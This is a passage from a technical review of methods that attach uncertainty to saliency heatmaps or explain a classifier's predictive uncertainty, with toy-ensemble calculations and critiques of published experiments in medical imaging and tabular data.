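Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, used percentiles instead. Their method, B-LRP, samples networks using dropout or another Bayesian approximation and applies layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to each, producing a set of heatmaps. A pixel that is positive in the 5th percentile map is positive in about 95% of these heatmaps. For a photograph that an ImageNet network classified as "castle", ordinary LRP marked both the castle and a lamppost in front of it. In the 5th percentile map, the castle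 stayed positive but the lamppost turned negative.

They also deleted pixels from 1,000 handwritten digits and 300 ImageNet photographs, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The class score fell faster at first when the pixels were ranked by the 5th percentile map than when they were ranked by ordinary LRP. This is some evidence that the 5th percentile map is better at finding the most important pixels, but the test replaced deleted pixels with random values, and the results of deletion tests depend on the replacement values.

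The 2021 paper renamed the 5th percentile the intersection and the 95th the union, and called the method UAI. The union marks whatever at least a small share of the sampled networks scored highly. To test both, Bykov and colleagues pasted handwritten digits onto unrelated photographs and trained an ensemble of 100 networks to name the digit. The table shows the share of positive attribution that fell on the digit and the chance that a random digit pixel outscored a random background pixel:

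| Map | Share on the digit | Chance that a digit pixel scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.936 | 0.497 |
| Intersection | 0.9999 | 0.156 |
| Union | 0.774 | 0.877 |

They conclude that the intersection is reliable but incomplete, while the union covers the whole digit but includes some false positives. Incompleteness alone doesn't explain why the intersection's score of 0.156 is far worse than guessing. The attributions of digit pixels probably vary a lot between networks, while those of background pixels stay near zero. Digit pixels would then rank below the background at a low percentile and above it at a high one. If so, the union finds the digit largely because the heatmaps disagree on its pixels.

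The intersection was also less dependable with a Laplace approximation. Its share on the digit was 0.783, compared with 0.851 for the mean map. The scores varied so widely between images that about a fifth of the intersection maps may have contained no positive attribution.

On microscope images of lung tissue, high percentiles agreed best with the cancer cells that pathologists had marked. The chance that a marked pixel scored higher than an unmarked one was 0.614 for the 5th percentile, 0.653 for an ordinary heatmap and 0.720 for the 99th percentile. Bykov and colleagues suggest high percentiles for screening, where missing a tumour is the greater danger, and low percentiles for showing the most certain regions. These scores measure plausibility, so they can't show which map best describes the network.

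All these summaries treat each pixel separately. If half the networks rely only on patch A and the other half only on B, the mean marks both patches and the intersection marks neither, although every network relied on one of them. Grouping similar heatmaps avoids this problem. Bykov and colleagues found seven groups among the heatmaps from one network's dropout runs on a picture of trousers.

### Choosing a method by its spread

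*Augmenting saliency maps with uncertainty* (Chakraborty, Gurram and colleagues, 2021) proposed adding uncertainty scores to heatmaps with both Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods. *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) later compared guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients when paired with ensembles, dropout, Flipout and DropConnect, which switches off random weights instead of units. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro used small photographs of objects and of facial expressions.

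In their examples, guided backpropagation had a higher mean and a lower standard deviation on the relevant parts of the image, and they recommend it with any of the four uncertainty methods. This is risky advice, because a heatmap that barely depends on the weights can't vary much between networks with different weights. Guided backpropagation had this fault in the weight randomisation test by Adebayo and colleagues.

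Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro also ran deletion and insertion tests with pixels ranked by either the mean map or the standard deviation map. For guided backpropagation on the ensemble, deleting the most variable pixels first gave a slightly better score than deleting those with the highest mean first in nine of the ten object categories. The most variable pixels were therefore about as important to the prediction as those with the highest mean, so a doctor who ignored every region with a high standard deviation could miss evidence the model used.

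Dividing by the mean is meant to correct for this. Roddan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Explainable Image Classification with Reduced Overconfidence for Tissue Characterisation*, with networks that recognise three kinds of brain tumour in images from a laser microscope probe that surgeons can use during an operation. They averaged the heatmaps of ten dropout runs and showed the coefficient of variation beside the average as a "risk map". Surgeons should trust a bright area only if its risk is low.

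Averaging raised a combined score, which is higher for heatmaps that are compact, consistent and sufficient to maintain the prediction. For Grad-CAM, the score rose from 76.6 to 77.7 on one network, from 29.3 to 48.0 on a smaller one and from 67.9 to 72.4 on ImageNet. For Score-CAM, it stayed the same to one decimal place in all three cases. Roddan and colleagues think Score-CAM was already less prone to overconfidence because it runs the network many times, but dropout may also have had no effect on its heatmaps.

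None of these scores test the risk map. Roddan and colleagues interpret the low risk in areas with high average attribution as a sign of precision. But the risk is a coefficient of variation, which divides the standard deviation by that average, so these areas would tend to have low risk even if the standard deviation were the same everywhere.

Other researchers report only an average. In *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) converted detectors of faked videos into Bayesian networks and averaged the saliency maps over the sampled networks, which they call Bayesian saliency. They compared the maps by eye, and for one detector the averaged maps were more diffuse than the ordinary ones, with blobs in the middle of the face.

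The conversion also changed some of the detectors. EfficientNet's accuracy at recognising fakes from five sources fell from 99.4% to 90.9%, so a Bayesian heatmap would describe a noticeably worse network than the one in use. ResNet18, which Kose and colleagues used for their heatmaps, lost only about one percentage point on the kind of fake they show.

### A certain prediction with uncertain reasons

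It is tempting to read a large explanation spread as a sign that the prediction is uncertain. The two are related by an identity. If the attributions add up to the logit, *z* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ, then

Var(*z*) = Σᵢ Var(*a*ᵢ) + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ).

To derive it, we write each attribution's deviation from its mean as *d*ᵢ, so the logit's deviation is Σᵢ *d*ᵢ. Squaring this sum gives each *d*ᵢ² once and each product *d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ with *i* < *j* twice. Averaging over the ensemble turns the squares into variances and the products into covariances. For Integrated Gradients, *z* is the logit minus the baseline's logit.

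In the toy ensemble, the logits have a variance of 2/3, all of which comes from B.

A second ensemble has members with weights of (3, 0, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0). When every intensity is 1, every member's logit is 3.

| | First ensemble | Second ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Variance of A | 0 | 2/3 |
| Variance of B | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Covariance of A and B | 0 | −2/3 |
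| Variance of the logit | 2/3 | 2/3 + 2/3 − 4/3 = 0 |

All three members of the second ensemble give a 95% probability of disease, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero by the entropy formula. But the variances in its spread map add up to 4/3, twice the total for the first ensemble. A variance map leaves out the covariances, so it can't show that the changes in A and B cancel. Some methods for tracing uncertainty to image regions do include covariances.

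This can easily happen if A and B show the same finding in every training image, since every way of dividing the weight between them then fits the training data equally well. The disagreement would matter for a patient with the finding in only one place. If A is black, the logits are 0, 2 and 1, and the probabilities range from 50% to 88%.

Each heatmap in the second ensemble also describes its own network faithfully. A hospital that uses only the first member should see (3, 0, 0), and the other two members' heatmaps are no reason to doubt it. They only show that another training run could have produced a network that relies on different parts of the image.

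Predictions can also differ when the heatmaps look the same. Software usually rescales each heatmap so that its brightest point has the value 1. Networks with weights of (1, 0.5, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) would then have identical heatmaps, although they give probabilities of 82%, 95% and 99.8%.

### Do uncertain predictions have unstable heatmaps?

The toy ensembles show that spread and predictive uncertainty need not rise together, but in practice they might. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose using epistemic uncertainty to decide whether an explanation is worth computing. If the uncertainty is high, the program switches to a more thorough method or postpones the explanation.

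They tested the idea on images with a small CNN that classifies tomato leaves from the PlantVillage collection as healthy or as having one of two diseases. They added noise at seven levels, including zero, to 100 test images. At each level they averaged the epistemic uncertainty, measured with 50 dropout runs, and the structural similarity between each image's clean and noisy heatmaps. The rank correlation between the two averages was −1.0 for both Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

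The correlation of −1.0 comes from only seven pairs of averages. More noise made the network less certain and changed the heatmaps more, so both averages moved steadily with the noise level. Anything else that rose steadily with noise would also have correlated perfectly with them. The result doesn't show that, of two equally noisy leaves, the one with the more uncertain prediction has the less stable heatmap. Stability here also means how well one network's heatmap withstands noise, which is different from agreement between networks.

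Mikriukov and colleagues show results for a few individual leaves. At the highest noise level, the similarity stayed above 0.47 for leaves with very low uncertainty and was about 0.3 for those with very high uncertainty. These examples come from the two extremes, so we can't infer from them how well uncertainty predicts stability for a typical leaf.

Their better evidence comes from tables of data about wine, beans and rice. They divided the rows into three groups by uncertainty, added the same amounts of noise to each group and compared SHAP explanations. The explanations were most stable in the low-uncertainty group and much less stable in the high-uncertainty group. This did not hold for every model and method. With LIME and a neural network on the wine data, leaving out the most uncertain half of the rows slightly lowered the average stability, from 0.747 to 0.725.

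*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* measured the rank correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and the instability of SHAP explanations across individual rows in ten tabular datasets. The correlation ranged from −0.31 to 0.68, depending on the dataset and the uncertainty measure, and most values were positive but modest. These results are probably a more realistic guide to how much one can learn about a single explanation from a single uncertainty score.

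Checking the uncertainty first also saves less computation for images. In the tabular experiments, LIME takes about 5,000 runs per explanation, so 50 dropout runs add only 1%. Mikriukov and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients with 50 steps, so the uncertainty check takes almost as much computation as the heatmap.

### Sanity checks for explanation spread

In *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024) adapt Adebayo and colleagues' tests to the spread of explanations. They randomise a network's weights layer by layer, or train it on shuffled labels, and expect the spread to increase because the network has lost information. They start with the layers closest to the input, which answers one of Binder and colleagues' objections to the original test.

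On a table of Californian house prices, they compared the size of the spread directly:

| Uncertainty method | Guided backpropagation, random weights | Guided backpropagation, shuffled labels | LIME, random weights | LIME, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| DropConnect | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Flipout | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Ensemble | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

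Only the ensemble passed every test. With Flipout, the spread consistently fell as more layers became random. This supports using ensembles, but the network was tiny and the data were not images.

For small photographs, they tested only dropout and counted both guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients as passing. But here they measured the structural similarity between the spread maps before and after randomisation, which falls whether the spread grows or shrinks. In their example, the Integrated Gradients spread map went almost blank as the weights became random, which should be a failure by their own criterion. After training on shuffled labels, the Integrated Gradients spread maps had hardly changed, with a similarity of 0.894 to the originals, and this also counted as a pass.

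The criterion is open to question because a correct spread map may fail it. If random weights leave a network almost unresponsive to the image, a faithful method should give every pixel a small attribution in every run. The spread should then shrink, and the map may be blank.

### Stable but unfaithful heatmaps

Even a sound measure of spread would not measure faithfulness. An edge detector applied to an X-ray gives the same picture for every member of an ensemble, so its spread is zero even though the picture contains no information about the networks. Guided backpropagation comes close to this. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps looked similar for a photograph and for the same photograph multiplied by the output of an edge detector.

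A stable heatmap can also faithfully show that a model relies on a bad reason for its prediction. Bykov and colleagues examined a network that had learned to recognise horses partly by a watermark in the corner of many horse photographs. The watermark stayed strongly positive in the 5th percentile map, so nearly all the sampled networks relied on it. Similarly, a spread map for the skin lesion classifier could show the ruler as one of the most certain parts of the explanation.

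## Which parts of an image make the model uncertain

An ordinary heatmap shows which regions of an image affect a classifier's score for a category. An uncertainty attribution treats the uncertainty estimate as the output and shows which regions raise or lower it. In the toy ensemble, all three members give patch A a weight of 2, while their weights for B are 1, −1 and 0. The heatmap of the average logit is (2, 0, 0), so the prediction comes entirely from A. The variance of the logits is 2/3 and comes entirely from B, so the map of the variance is (0, 2/3, 0).

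In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) argue that when a prediction is uncertain, a map should explain the uncertainty instead of the prediction. An uncertain prediction and its heatmap may both depend on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights. An ordinary heatmap also requires choosing one category, which is awkward when several are about equally likely.

### Gradients of uncertainty

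The simplest method replaces the logit with an uncertainty score and computes the gradient as before. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, did this for networks that predict a number *y*. They split its variance into two parts:

Var(*y*) = Var over weights of E[*y* | weights] + average over weights of Var(*y* | weights).

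The part before the plus sign is epistemic, because it measures how much networks with different weights disagree. The other part is aleatoric. If σ is the square root of either part, the importance of feature *i* is

*I*ᵢ = average over test examples of |∂σ/∂*x*ᵢ|.

They tested this on 500 points from the formula *y* = 7 sin(*x*₁) + 3 |cos(*x*₂/2)| · noise. The epistemic uncertainty was sensitive to *x*₁, which determines the shape of the curve, and the aleatoric uncertainty to *x*₂, which determines the amount of noise. They also used a dataset about a ship's gas turbine in which the temperature and pressure of the incoming air never varied. The model's epistemic uncertainty was very sensitive to these two features, since any change in them would take the model beyond its training data. A map of the prediction would not have shown this, because the predictions hardly depended on either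 feature.

All their datasets were tabular, but the same gradient can give a heatmap for one image. For a classifier, the result depends heavily on the measure of uncertainty. These are the gradients of the entropy measures for the toy ensemble, with every intensity at 1:

| Output | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | −0.410 | 0.089 | 0 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | −0.361 | 0.020 | 0 |
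| Epistemic uncertainty | −0.048 | 0.069 | 0 |

Brightening A raises all three probabilities of disease towards 100%, which lowers every kind of uncertainty. A map of absolute values, like the one Depeweg and colleagues use, would hide the minus signs. For total uncertainty, it would rank A far above B and look much like the heatmap of the prediction. B ranks first only in the epistemic map, and by a small margin.

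### Passing the uncertainty backwards

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, object that raw uncertainty gradients are often tiny and produce scattered maps. Their method, UA-Backprop, instead divides the uncertainty among the categories, then the logits and finally the pixels. With *N* ensemble members, category *j*'s part of the epistemic uncertainty is

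*U*ⱼ = −*p̄*ⱼ ln *p̄*ⱼ + (1/*N*) Σₘ *p*ⱼₘ ln *p*ⱼₘ,

where *p*ⱼₘ is member *m*'s probability for the category and *p̄*ⱼ the average. Adding up *U*ⱼ over the categories gives the mutual information. In each member, logit *i* then receives a share of *U*ⱼ proportional to

exp((1[*i* = *j*] − *p*ᵢₘ)/τ),

where 1[*i* = *j*] is 1 for the category's own logit and 0 for the others, and τ controls how evenly the shares are spread. Finally, the method multiplies the uncertainty that each logit has received by a heatmap of that logit, and averages the results over the members. Wang and colleagues use FullGrad heatmaps, rescaled so that all the scores are positive and add up to 1.

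The rescaling makes the scores in the finished map add up to the uncertainty, even if the heatmaps mark the wrong pixels. The method also assumes that the regions that drive a logit are the ones that make it uncertain, which is false for the toy ensemble. Every member's heatmap for "disease" gives A the highest score. The "healthy" logit is constant, so its heatmap is even. UA-Backprop would therefore rank A above B, although the members disagree only about B.

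To test the maps, Wang and colleagues blurred the pixels with the highest scores and measured how far the epistemic uncertainty fell. These are the largest proportional reductions from blurring up to 5% of the pixels in each image:

| Method | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-Backprop | 0.850 | 0.848 | 0.302 | 0.758 |
| Plain gradient | 0.741 | 0.798 | 0.276 | 0.705 |
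| FullGrad | 0.869 | 0.772 | 0.274 | 0.709 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.515 | 0.971 | 0.318 | 0.896 |

UA-Backprop had the best average over the four datasets and two limits on blurring, 0.607 against 0.581 for Blur Integrated Gradients. But at the 5% limit, Blur Integrated Gradients did better on every dataset except MNIST. It may have an advantage in this test because it also works by blurring the image. The score is based on the largest reduction in uncertainty reached at any point, so it doesn't count any rise when further blurring makes the image unfamiliar.

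Wang and colleagues also used the maps to guide training on small sets of 500 to 4,000 images. Average accuracy rose from 48.8% without the maps to 50.7% with Integrated Gradients and 51.4% with UA-Backprop, so most of the gain didn't depend on the new method.

### The covariance of the heatmaps

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, start from the ensemble members' ordinary heatmaps. If *a*ᵢₘ is member *m*'s attribution for patch *i* and *ā*ᵢ is the average over members, they compute

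*R*ᵢⱼ = (1/*N*) Σₘ (*a*ᵢₘ − *ā*ᵢ)(*a*ⱼₘ − *ā*ⱼ).

This is the covariance of the attributions of patches *i* and *j*. When each heatmap adds up to its member's output, all the entries of *R* together add up to the variance of the outputs. A table with one entry for every pair of pixels is too large to read, so Bley and colleagues reduce it to a heatmap in two ways:

diagonal score of *i* = *R*ᵢᵢ

marginal score of *i* = Σⱼ *R*ᵢⱼ.

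In the toy ensemble, *R* is nonzero only for B with itself, so the diagonal and marginal maps are both (0, 2/3, 0). They differ for the ensemble with weights (3, 0, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0), whose members all have a logit of 3. The diagonal map is (2/3, 2/3, 0), even though the predictions don't vary. The marginal map includes the negative covariance between A and B, so it is correctly (0, 0, 0).

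The diagonal map is the same as the variance map used to show explanation spread, so one picture can show both how much the explanation varies between members and where the predictive uncertainty comes from. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* that this holds only for certain heatmap methods. LIME and sampled Shapley values vary from run to run even for a single network, and this random variation would count as predictive uncertainty.

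Bley and colleagues tested their method on seven tabular datasets with ensembles of ten networks. They replaced the highest-scoring features first and tracked the variance of the predictions for the 100 most uncertain test examples. The average score, where lower is better, was 0.269 for the diagonal version with LRP, 0.284 for the marginal version and 0.288 for LRP applied directly to the variance. Shapley value sampling scored 0.303 and the plain gradient 0.482. The methods ranked similarly with dropout.

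The diagonal version surprisingly ranked first, even though it leaves out the interactions between features. Bley and colleagues suggest that the interactions are only valid close to the original example, while the test moves further away with every feature it replaces. If so, the test partly favors maps that stay useful after large changes over maps that best describe the uncertainty of the original example.

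Bley and colleagues' image experiment comes closer to having a known answer. They trained five CNNs to classify photographs of celebrities as male or female, after removing every photograph with eyeglasses from the training set. On test photographs with eyeglasses, the uncertainty map marked the glasses as a main source of uncertainty. After further training on the removed photographs, the share of uncertainty attributed to the glasses fell, and accuracy rose from 97.9% to 98.2%. The results were similar for hats. A hospital could use such a map to discover, for example, that its classifier was trained on too few X-rays with pacemakers. But Bley and colleagues tested the map on the 100 photographs whose uncertainty had fallen most after the extra training, where the missing feature was most likely to be the cause. The map may be less clear when the model is uncertain about a photograph for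 several reasons.

### Shapley values of entropy

Shapley values can explain uncertainty once we define what a set of visible patches is worth. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, use conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label *Y* when only the features in *S* are known:

*v*(*S*) = H(*Y* | *x*_S).

The Shapley values then add up to the difference between the entropy with all the features known and the entropy with none.

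For the toy ensemble with a black fill-in, the entropy of the average probability is 0.693 nats with everything hidden, 0.365 with only A visible, 0.693 with only B visible and 0.414 with both. The Shapley values are −0.303 for A and 0.024 for B. Using mutual information as *v* instead of total entropy changes them to −0.020 and 0.054. The maps differ because, as *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) notes, each definition of *v* answers a different question.

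The negative signs are useful because they show a doctor that A makes the ensemble more certain, whereas the values in a diagonal covariance map can never be negative. But estimating the signed values for an image takes many predictions on partly hidden versions of it. These versions may raise the epistemic uncertainty simply because they look unfamiliar.

### Separate maps for missing and conflicting evidence

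An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence *e*ₖ for each category *k*. It can be uncertain because it has little evidence or because it has evidence for several categories. *Visualizing Uncertainty* proposes the Uncertainty Activation Map, which shows each case in a separate picture. The belief in category *k* is *b*ₖ = *e*ₖ/*S*, where *S* = Σₖ (*e*ₖ + 1). The beliefs and the vacuity, or lack of evidence, add up to 1.

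The method computes a FullGrad heatmap *G*ₖ for every category and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The map of missing evidence is

vacuity at a pixel = 1 − Σₖ *b*ₖ*G*ₖ.

For conflicting evidence, or dissonance, the method considers every pair of categories with a belief above 0.1. The published formula multiplies several terms, but apart from a tiny constant it simplifies to

dissonance at a pixel = average over pairs of min(*G*ᵢ, *G*ⱼ) · (*b*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)/2.

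Dissonance is high where both categories' heatmaps are bright. For one photograph of a cat, the beliefs were 0.35 for "cat" and 0.37 for "dog", with a vacuity of 0.28. The dissonance map marked the face and upper body, where the two animals look alike.

The formula suits this case, but it can miss conflicts between different parts of an image. Another photograph showed a parachutist above the Statue of Liberty, and the network's beliefs were 0.47 for "parachute" and 0.33 for "church". The "parachute" heatmap was concentrated on the parachutist and the "church" heatmap on the statue. The smaller of the two scores is low wherever only one heatmap is bright, so the formula assigns little dissonance to either object, even though the two objects cause the conflict. Rescaling the dissonance map for display could still make them stand out.

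A more basic problem is that the vacuity map shows where the network found no evidence, but not whether evidence there would have helped. The map is an ordinary heatmap with its values inverted, so any pixel that no category uses gets a vacuity of 1. The black border of an X-ray would show the maximum lack of evidence even if the network were almost certain of the diagnosis.

*Visualizing Uncertainty* also shows a brain scan from an Alzheimer's dataset, with beliefs of 0.49 for very mild and 0.36 for mild dementia and a vacuity of 0.37. These figures can't all be right, because they add up to 1.22 instead of 1. In tests on this dataset, FullGrad barely separated pixels with high and low vacuity. The difference between removing them first and last, which is better when more negative, was −0.04 for FullGrad and −0.62 for maps based on Integrated Gradients. The dissonance results come from only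 33 scans and five images of handwritten digits.

The method spreads the uncertainty of the whole image over its regions instead of measuring each region separately. *Visualizing Uncertainty* acknowledges this limit and gives the example of a dog whose face alone might have a vacuity of 0.1 and whose body might have a vacuity of 0.7. Measuring these values would require running the network once per region, so an image with 50 regions would need 50 runs instead of one.

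### Changing the image until the model is certain

CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations) searches for an image that is similar to the original but that the classifier would be certain about, and shows the difference between the two as a heatmap. A search that only follows the uncertainty gradient can fail. Antorán and colleagues found that one step in this direction produced a noisy, unrealistic digit that the classifier was certain about.

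CLUE therefore uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress an image into a short list of numbers and redraw it from that list. The possible lists form a latent space. CLUE searches this space for the list *z* that minimises

*L*(*z*) = H(*y* | *g*(*z*)) + *d*(*g*(*z*), *x*₀),

where *g*(*z*) is the redrawn image, H is the classifier's uncertainty about it and *d* measures its distance from the original image *x*₀. The distance is

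*d* = λₓ · (sum of absolute pixel changes) + λ_y · (change in the prediction).

The search starts from the compressed original and moves *z* down the gradient of *L* for 3 to 35 steps. Starting from slightly different values of *z* can produce several explanations for the same image. Antorán and colleagues set λ_y to 0 in most experiments, so the new image could belong to a different category.

We don't need a generator for the toy ensemble. If we minimise the variance of the logit, (2/3)*x*_B², plus 0.4 times the total change in intensity, the best solution dims B from 1 to 0.3 and leaves A alone. If we use total entropy instead of the variance, brightening A lowers the uncertainty faster than dimming B does. CLUE could then strengthen the evidence for the disease instead of removing the part the members disagree about, so the image it produces doesn't always show what made the model uncertain.

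Antorán and colleagues trained another generator on real data and treated its artificial examples as the truth, so they knew the correct probability of every label. A combined score from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) measured how much real uncertainty each method removed and how little it changed the example. For the epistemic uncertainty of handwritten digits, CLUE scored 0.26 and the gradient method 0.66. U-FIDO, which hides some pixels and fills them in with a generator, scored 0.38. On a dataset with only four features, U-FIDO did better than CLUE, scoring 0.36 against 0.52.

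They also ran a user study with machine learning students, ten for each method. The students saw one example about which a model was uncertain and one about which it was certain, and predicted whether the model would be certain about a third. The data were tables about law school admissions and criminal reoffending. The certain example came from CLUE, from the gradient method, from a person who picked a similar case, or at random:

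| Source of the certain example | All questions | Model certain | Model uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% | 71% | 96% |
| Chosen by a person | 62% | 38% | 93% |
| Random | 62% | 31% | 100% |
| Gradient method | 53% | 21% | 93% |

CLUE's advantage comes almost entirely from cases when the model was certain. The other groups apparently answered "uncertain" most of the time, which is right whenever the model is uncertain. The result is still impressive, since CLUE did better even than real examples chosen by a person.

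In a smaller study of digits, Antorán and colleagues removed sevens with a crossed stem and fours with a closed top from the training set, so the model was uncertain about them. Five students who saw CLUE explanations correctly predicted the model's certainty for 88% of new digits, compared with 67% for five who saw only labelled examples. This suggests that the explanations also work for simple images, but ten people are too few to show how large the benefit is. Neither study tested whether the students made better decisions with the model's help.

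The main objection to CLUE is that some of the changes it marks may be the generator's errors. Antorán and colleagues found that a weak autoencoder lowered the classifier's uncertainty by compressing and redrawing a digit, before any search. The resulting map marked strokes that the autoencoder couldn't draw, whether or not the classifier was uncertain about them. A generator trained on few images with surgical clips might similarly erase them from an X-ray, and the doctor would see them marked as a source of uncertainty. Larger autoencoders reduced the problem, and developers can train them on unlabelled images, which hospitals have in large numbers. But more images from the same hospital may not help with features that are rare there.

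The problem probably gets worse with complicated images. In Wang and colleagues' blurring test at the 5% limit, CLUE reduced uncertainty by 0.874 on handwritten digits, slightly more than UA-Backprop, but by only 0.352 on house numbers, where UA-Backprop reached 0.758. A variant called δ-CLUE scored 0.901 on the digits and 0.295 on the house numbers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CLUE, which marks pixels to redraw, not to blur. If a stroke should be longer, for example, CLUE would give high scores to the empty background beyond its end, where blurring does little.

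### Finding what uncertain images have in common

A map for one image can't show a developer which kinds of image are causing trouble. Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, look for visual patterns, or concepts, that recur in a classifier's uncertain predictions. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the uncertainty of each image, for example with Monte Carlo dropout.
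2. Fit two bell curves to the uncertainty scores to divide the images into a certain and an uncertain group.
3. Cut the images in each group into patches, convert these into lists of features with a pretrained network, and break the table of features *F* down into concepts: *F* ≈ *WV*ᵀ. No entry may be negative. *V* describes the concepts, and *W* records how strongly each patch contains them.
4. Vary the strength of each concept and measure how much the probability of belonging to the uncertain group changes.

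Averaging the last step over many images gives each concept's importance for the whole dataset. In one example, a classifier trained only on dog breeds labelled a white wolf as a Samoyed. The concepts that explained the prediction were a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, while those that explained the uncertainty were a wolf's head, fur and legs. Even when the two maps mark the same part of an animal, the concepts show how the network interpreted it.

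Roberts and colleagues mixed 1,000 photographs of dogs with 150 of unfamiliar objects and added noise or blur to 10% of the dog photographs. The task was to set aside the damaged photographs, which are useless for further training, and keep the unfamiliar ones. Averaged over six kinds of damage, ranking photographs by how strongly they contained noise concepts scored 88.4 out of 100. Ranking them by the importance of those concepts scored 86.1, and ranking them by total uncertainty scored 79.9.

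These results support the idea that concepts can separate different causes of uncertainty. But the concept method had an advantage, because a small classifier trained to recognise noise picked out the relevant concepts in place of a human inspector. The importance scores from step 4 also did worse than simply measuring how much of a concept was present. Roberts and colleagues suspect that changing one concept hardly affects the score of an image that is already very uncertain, which resembles the saturation problem of ordinary gradients. The concept method can also miss small details because it uses fixed-size patches.

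### Problems inherited from ordinary heatmaps

Most uncertainty maps are built from ordinary heatmaps and can fail for the same reasons. Guided backpropagation maps that barely depend on the weights would hide the members' disagreement, as with explanation spread. Gradient times input and LRP give black pixels a score of zero in every member, so they can't attribute any uncertainty to a dark pocket of air on an X-ray. Bley and colleagues had this problem in a study of electricity prices and replaced each input *x* with four versions, such as 1 − *x* and 1 + *x*, so that at least one was always nonzero.

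The diagonal map is also affected by terms that softmax ignores, such as one added equally to every logit. Suppose the first toy member adds 10 times the intensity of C to both its "disease" logit and its "healthy" logit. Its probabilities and every entropy measure stay the same. But the variance of the attributions for the "disease" logit becomes 22.2 for C and 0.67 for B, so the diagonal map peaks at C even though C has no effect on any diagnosis. Explaining the difference between the two logits avoids this because the added term cancels.

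Filling in hidden regions is an even bigger problem for uncertainty maps than for ordinary heatmaps. One test hides a map's highest-scoring regions and checks whether uncertainty falls. But hiding them can make the image unfamiliar, which should raise epistemic uncertainty. A correct map can then fail the test because the uncertainty estimate is working as intended.

A faithful uncertainty map also reproduces the faults of the estimate it explains. For example, if every member of an ensemble relies in the same way on a ruler beside a skin lesion, a map of the ensemble's disagreement does not highlight the ruler.

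### Scoring uncertainty maps

Schiller and colleagues evaluated uncertainty maps on five properties, four of which they adapted from the evaluation of ordinary explanations. They added conveyance, which is how reliably a known increase in uncertainty shows up in the map. Two of the metrics below compare maps by both cosine similarity and rank correlation, which makes eight metrics in all:

| Property | Metric | Better score |
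|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Feature flipping: uncertainty as the highest-scoring features are replaced | Lower |
| Consistency | Repeatability: similarity of maps from runs with different random numbers | Higher |
| Continuity | Relative input stability: largest relative change in the map per relative change in the input | Lower |
| Compactness | Complexity: entropy of the map's scores | Lower |
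| Conveyance | Relative rank improvement: how far a feature rises in the map after it is made unusual | Higher |
| Conveyance | Uncertainty conveyance similarity: agreement with a linear estimate of how dropout noise changes the heatmap | Higher |

They applied Bley and colleagues' diagonal method to dropout and DropConnect, combining it with several heatmap methods. They used a wine quality table with 11 features and the MNIST images of handwritten digits.

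On the wine data, LRP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best on most metrics. The rank correlation between repeated maps was at least 0.96 for all three, but below 0.02 for sampled Shapley values and below 0.13 for LIME. This fits the warning that methods with random sampling don't meet the requirements of the covariance approach. DropConnect gave better feature flipping scores than dropout on both datasets, but the comparison was unequal because Schiller and colleagues used DropConnect only in the last layer of each network and dropout in several layers.

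On MNIST, the methods were harder to tell apart. With DropConnect, feature flipping scores ranged only from 0.490 for GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values, which did best, to 0.512 for LRP, which did worst. LRP produced the most compact maps. All the methods had a rank correlation of 1.000 between repeated maps. Schiller and colleagues say that the maps may really be that stable, or that the metric may not be sensitive enough for images.

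No single metric is enough, because each can give a bad map a good score. A map that never changes has perfect repeatability, and one that marks a single random pixel is as compact as possible. On the wine data, sampled Shapley values had the best score for relative input stability, even though their rankings were almost unrelated from one run to the next. Feature flipping ranked the methods fairly consistently across wines, with an average correlation of 0.845 between examples, but on MNIST the correlation fell to 0.261.

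The two conveyance metrics hardly correlate with each other. Schiller and colleagues conclude that they measure different aspects of conveyance, but relative rank improvement also has a fault that makes it hard to interpret. It is

(old rank − new rank) / old rank,

so a feature that rises from fourth place to first scores 0.75, while one that falls from first to fourth scores −3. If the ranks of 11 features were random, the average would be about −0.65. Sampled Shapley values scored about −0.50 on the wine data, which is close to that. All the MNIST scores were negative too, between −0.14 and −0.44, which looks as if inverting the colours of a patch made it less important in the uncertainty map. With 25 or more patches, however, random ranks would average about −1 or lower, so the MNIST maps did better than chance.

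## Using explanations to detect wrong predictions

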